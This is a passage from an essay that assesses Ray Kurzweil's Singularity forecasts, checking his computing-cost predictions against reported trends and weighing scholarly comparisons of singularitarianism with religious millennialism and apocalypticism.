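Computing has kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was a student at MIT, and that the next 25 years would bring another billionfold gain. He was a student in the late 1960s, so the first gain had taken about forty years, or a doubling every sixteen months. The second would require a doubling every ten months. Kurzweil now reports a doubling every sixteen months since 2005, a pace that would bring a gain of about 440,000 times in 25 years, less than a two-thousandth of what he forecast.

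By these figures, the growth rate has changed little in well over half a century, which counts against both an early ceiling and Kurzweil's second exponential. He described his sixth paradigm to Edge, in *The Singularity*, as massively parallel computing in three dimensions. It has arrived only in part, because the chips behind today's AI are massively parallel but are still silicon integrated circuits, which belong to his fifth paradigm. Language models became widely capable on those chips, so their success supports Kurzweil's optimism about AI more than his account of hardware.

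Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 also requires machines that work safely inside the brain's blood vessels and connect its neurons to computers, and we can't infer how quickly those will develop from progress in chips or software. Better AI may well speed up the biological research, but researchers would still have to test their devices in living tissue, where Grassie's doubts about modelling cells apply most directly.

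## The Singularity as a secular form of millennialism

Kurzweil predicts an end to involuntary death. According to Žáčková's summary of the essay, the hope of near-immortality is central to Grassie's reading of singularitarianism as an essentially religious movement.

Grassie's comparison of the Singularity to millennialism is separate from his technical objections. His doubts about computing power and living cells don't depend on it, and religious hopes among Kurzweil's readers are not evidence about how fast computers will improve. The comparison works better as an explanation of why the forecast appeals to people. It also seems to be a warning, since Grassie cites Hofstadter's view that the Singularity would mix good with bad, whereas a millennium is supposed to eliminate the bad.

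### Metaphors and meanings

The essay's subtitle refers to metaphors and meanings, and "singularity" is itself a metaphor. How millennial it sounds depends on how one explains it. Vinge used it for a point beyond which people can't foresee what superhuman minds will do, and this usage carries no promise of a better life. Kurzweil prefers the comparison with a black hole's event horizon, but he adds that seeing past the horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". He needs that qualification because he describes life on the other side in some detail, including the end of ageing.

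Bess reads Kurzweil's story as a grand narrative of redemption, like those of the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Such narratives give meaning to the present by presenting it as a step toward a worthwhile end. In *Theologies of Information*, Wiley (2017) also pairs Kurzweil with Teilhard, who thought evolution was converging on a final union with God. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, the universe "wakes up" and acquires godlike attributes.

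Kurzweil is fairly open about this. Geraci (2010) points out in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion. But Kurzweil insists in his 2005 book that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith, and he complains that traditional religion makes excuses for death.

Journalists often use the comparison with religion as a put-down. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* refers to the singularitarians' "creed", says that people have always longed to escape death, and mentions the nickname "rapture of the geeks". Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls Kurzweil "kooky", but bases its scepticism on a comparison of his claims with current research. It says that neuroscientists and geneticists keep finding new levels of complexity, which have held up medical applications.

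Grassie was unlikely to use "religious" as an insult, since he ran an institute for religion and science and, at Yale, recommended a vision of the future guided by a deity. His and Hansell's introduction for Metanexus describes the transhumanist future, at first glance, as "life lived more abundantly", which echoes a promise of Jesus in the Gospel of John. "Millennialism" is a narrower charge, which religious people have long made against each other. In the fifth century, Augustine argued that the thousand years in Revelation stood for the present age of the Church, not a coming paradise on earth. A believer can therefore reject a forecast as millennialist without rejecting all religious hope.

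Peters made a similar criticism in the same book, on explicitly Christian grounds. Szymański reports that Peters quoted the line from Revelation in which God makes all things new, and rejected the Enlightenment assumption that whatever is new must be better.

### Norman Cohn's five marks

The historian Norman Cohn proposed the best-known definition of millennialism in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of revolutionary sects in medieval Europe. He wrote that millennial believers expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous.

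Imminence fits Kurzweil's prediction well, since many of his readers in 2005 could expect to be alive for the Singularity in 2045, and he had just co-written a health guide on living long enough to benefit from it. But the believers Cohn described also expected salvation to come suddenly, while Kurzweil describes a smooth acceleration in which human-level AI arrives sixteen years before the Singularity.

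The Singularity at first fits the terrestrial mark of millennialism, because the change happens within history, to people who go on living in this world. It fits less well later, when intelligence spreads through the universe and many people may spend much of their time in virtual environments.

Cohn used "collective" to mean that the faithful would enjoy salvation as a group. Kurzweil's version is collective in its reach, because he expects new technologies to become cheap enough for nearly everyone. The benefits don't depend on belief, so there are no chosen people and nobody is damned.

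The description "total" fits the Singularity about halfway. Kurzweil expects technology to transform death, the body, the mind and eventually the matter of the universe, which is about as total as a change can be. But the believers Cohn described expected perfection, and Kurzweil gives a chapter of his 2005 book to the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Milder forecasts fall well short of total change. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, notes that some people expect technology to improve the quality of life even if it never brings eternal life.

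Kurzweil's Singularity lacks the miraculous mark of millennialism. The medieval sects Cohn described relied on supernatural help, whereas Kurzweil relies on engineers, investors and a supposed regularity in technological history. Many scholars leave the miraculous out of their definitions so that they can apply the term to secular movements such as revolutionary communism. The Singularity fits this looser definition fairly easily, but that can't show that Kurzweil's forecast is religious, because the definition omits the feature that most clearly separates him from those sects.

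### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the likeness goes deeper. He gives the name "Apocalyptic AI" to popular books, above all by Moravec and Kurzweil, that promise immortality through copying minds into machines. He compares them with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and Revelation:

| Ancient apocalypses | Apocalyptic AI, according to Geraci |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | Slow, forgetful and mortal bodies hold minds back |
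| God will soon defeat evil | Evolution will soon overcome the body's limits |
| A new kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds running as software in robotic or virtual bodies |
| The dead rise | Computers recreate the dead as near-perfect replicas |
| God has planned the outcome | Technological progress makes the outcome inevitable |

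In the last row, inevitable evolution takes the place of God's plan, which partly substitutes for Cohn's missing miracle. The row on the dead is almost literal, since Kurzweil hopes to recreate his own father, as *Machines of Loving Grace* also relates. According to Geraci, Moravec and Kurzweil believe that a person's identity lies in a pattern of neural activity, not in a particular body, so an accurate enough replica would be as good as the original.

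Other rows suit Moravec better than Kurzweil. Geraci attributes to both a dualism in which the mind is valuable and the body is a hindrance. He makes an exception for the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains while keeping their bodies. But Kurzweil's route to 2045 also begins with machines inside living brains. He did write in 1999 that people "don't always need real bodies", though he was talking about virtual environments.

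Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalypticism that pervades Western culture. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, both natural and manufactured objects have spiritual power, and in the early days of industrial robots, Japanese factories often welcomed them with Shinto rites. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci takes this to show that a robotics culture can have religious roots without promising an escape from the body. The contrast does show that Apocalyptic AI is not the only possible view of robots, but it is weak evidence about what causes that view, because Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion.

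Grassie argues, more modestly and more plausibly, that the religious content of forecasts like Kurzweil's should be open to discussion because such forecasts influence public debate and give people reasons to fund robotics, whether or not they are accurate. By 2010 the ideas had spread from popular-science books to magazines such as Rolling Stone and had helped to launch Singularity University in California.

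### The Rapture and the idea of progress

In the same 2012 issue of the journal *Zygon* as Tirosh-Samuelson's essay, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared the Singularity with popular Christian views of the future. Many American evangelicals teach that Christ will take believers up from the earth in the Rapture, in most versions before a time of terrible suffering. Like Kurzweil, the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey expected the decisive events within a generation.

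Yet the phrase "Rapture of the geeks" is misleading, because the Rapture differs from Kurzweil's forecast in other ways. The Rapture interrupts a world that is getting worse and removes the faithful from it, whereas Kurzweil thinks the world is getting better and that people will bring about the great change themselves. A closer Christian parallel is postmillennialism, a view popular among American Protestants in the nineteenth century. Postmillennialists expected Christ to return only after Christians had gradually brought about the golden age.

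The New York Review of Books finds in Kurzweil an older idea, that the essence of a human being is a spark of consciousness in a mortal body, found in Platonism, some versions of Christianity and Gnosticism. It also names a more recent forerunner, the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined humanity becoming atoms in space that communicate by radiation and perhaps finally turn into light.

Oliver Krüger, a German scholar of religion, rejected the Gnostic comparison in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005). Gnostics saw the body as part of a corrupt creation and wanted to return to a divine origin, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil see the body as an inadequate machine that progress will replace. Krüger therefore traced their ideas to modern beliefs about progress and usefulness.

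The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the belief in progress was Christian eschatology in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that in eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, while the idea of progress extends into the future something already at work in the present, such as the growth of science. By Blumenberg's criterion, Kurzweil's prediction expresses a belief in progress, since he extrapolates from existing computers. He resembles the eschatologists mainly in giving progress a date and a destination.

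James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the IEET, traces technological millennialism to 1626, around the time of Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. Bacon's story describes an island whose research college seeks, among other things, to prolong life. Hughes thinks the wish to transform life radically is ancient and found in many cultures. People once expressed it mainly through religion, and from the Enlightenment onwards they also expressed it through science. If he is right, Kurzweil may resemble the apocalyptic writers because he shares their wish, without having inherited it from them.

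### Whether the likeness counts against the forecast

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. People told myths about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, and those myths were not evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, goes further in *technological singularity as religious* (2011) and doesn't accept that being religious would be a weakness. He agrees that the Singularity is not in itself a religion, but he considers it compatible with religious views.

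According to Szymański, Blackford answered Peters by saying that transhumanists base their forecasts on facts, not on the idea that only God can bring about something truly new. In the reply that Metanexus published, Blackford added that Kurzweil's ideas don't represent the whole transhumanist movement. So even if critics showed that Kurzweil's ideas are religious, they wouldn't have shown the same about most of the movement.

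In *God in the Machine*, Meghan O'Gieblyn (2017) describes her experience of both kinds of hope. She grew up in a millennial sect and first read Kurzweil in 2006. His prophecies seemed different to her because science supported them, but she came to see transhumanism as "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", a phrase that Michael Baggot quotes in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*. Both impressions can be correct, since a forecast may have both religious origins and scientific support.

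A further defence, that Singularity forecasts can fail, does not distinguish them from religious forecasts, many of which have failed. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ on October 22, 1844. When nothing visible happened, some of them decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven. How a forecaster responds to contrary evidence matters more. Kurzweil does better than the Millerites, because he publishes graded lists of his predictions and admits to some errors. But he grades himself very generously, and he has kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity although computing has improved much more slowly than his calculation for that date requires.

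The logician Selmer Bringsjord (2011) and two co-authors ask what kind of reason people have for believing in the Singularity, rather than what the belief resembles. In their full chapter, published in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, they distinguish three possible grounds for believing in events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. A rationalist has a deductive argument, an empiricist has observations that make the event probable, and a fideist has neither and believes on faith. Bringsjord and his co-authors find that belief in the Singularity meets neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard. They conclude that it is fideistic, which may be acceptable in religion but not in science. They don't conclude that the Singularity won't happen.

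"Fideist" is still too strong a word for Kurzweil. He offers hundreds of pages of argument, and believing something because of a weak argument is different from believing it without one. Calling him a fideist also treats the Singularity as a single event, although Kurzweil combines several forecasts that have very different support. The case for human-level AI by about 2029 now rests partly on how existing systems perform, and forecasters who don't share his hopes for immortality have reached similar dates. Nothing comparable supports the claim that people will merge with machines by 2045 or bring back the dead.

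The likeness to religion may help explain why Kurzweil and his readers are so confident about those other claims. People tend to ask for less evidence when they badly want something to be true, and few things are more desirable than not dying. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, makes a version of this argument in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*. He describes how biases typical of millennial thinking lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, or to become fatalistic about reducing them. Someone who thinks a good outcome is inevitable, for instance, has little reason to work for it. Hughes wants people to know about these biases so they can separate sound estimates from wishes and fears, but he doesn't think the biases justify dismissing every large forecast as millennial hysteria.

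Whether hope distorts the predicted dates is an empirical question. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the popular theory that forecasters place the Singularity just within their own lifetimes. They found no sign of this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, but more than a third of the predictions fell between 15 and 25 years after the forecaster made them, whatever the decade. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his prediction fits the pattern only if his health regime keeps him alive until then.

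*Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that Kurzweil's confidence has a simpler source than religion, namely his belief in his own forecasting record. Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86%, and Bill Gates once called him the best at predicting the future of AI.

If hope were the main cause of Kurzweil's mistakes, they should be worst where he has the most to gain. His forecasts about ageing and medicine have done badly, but he was also far too optimistic about carbon nanotube chips, which do not themselves offer eternal life.
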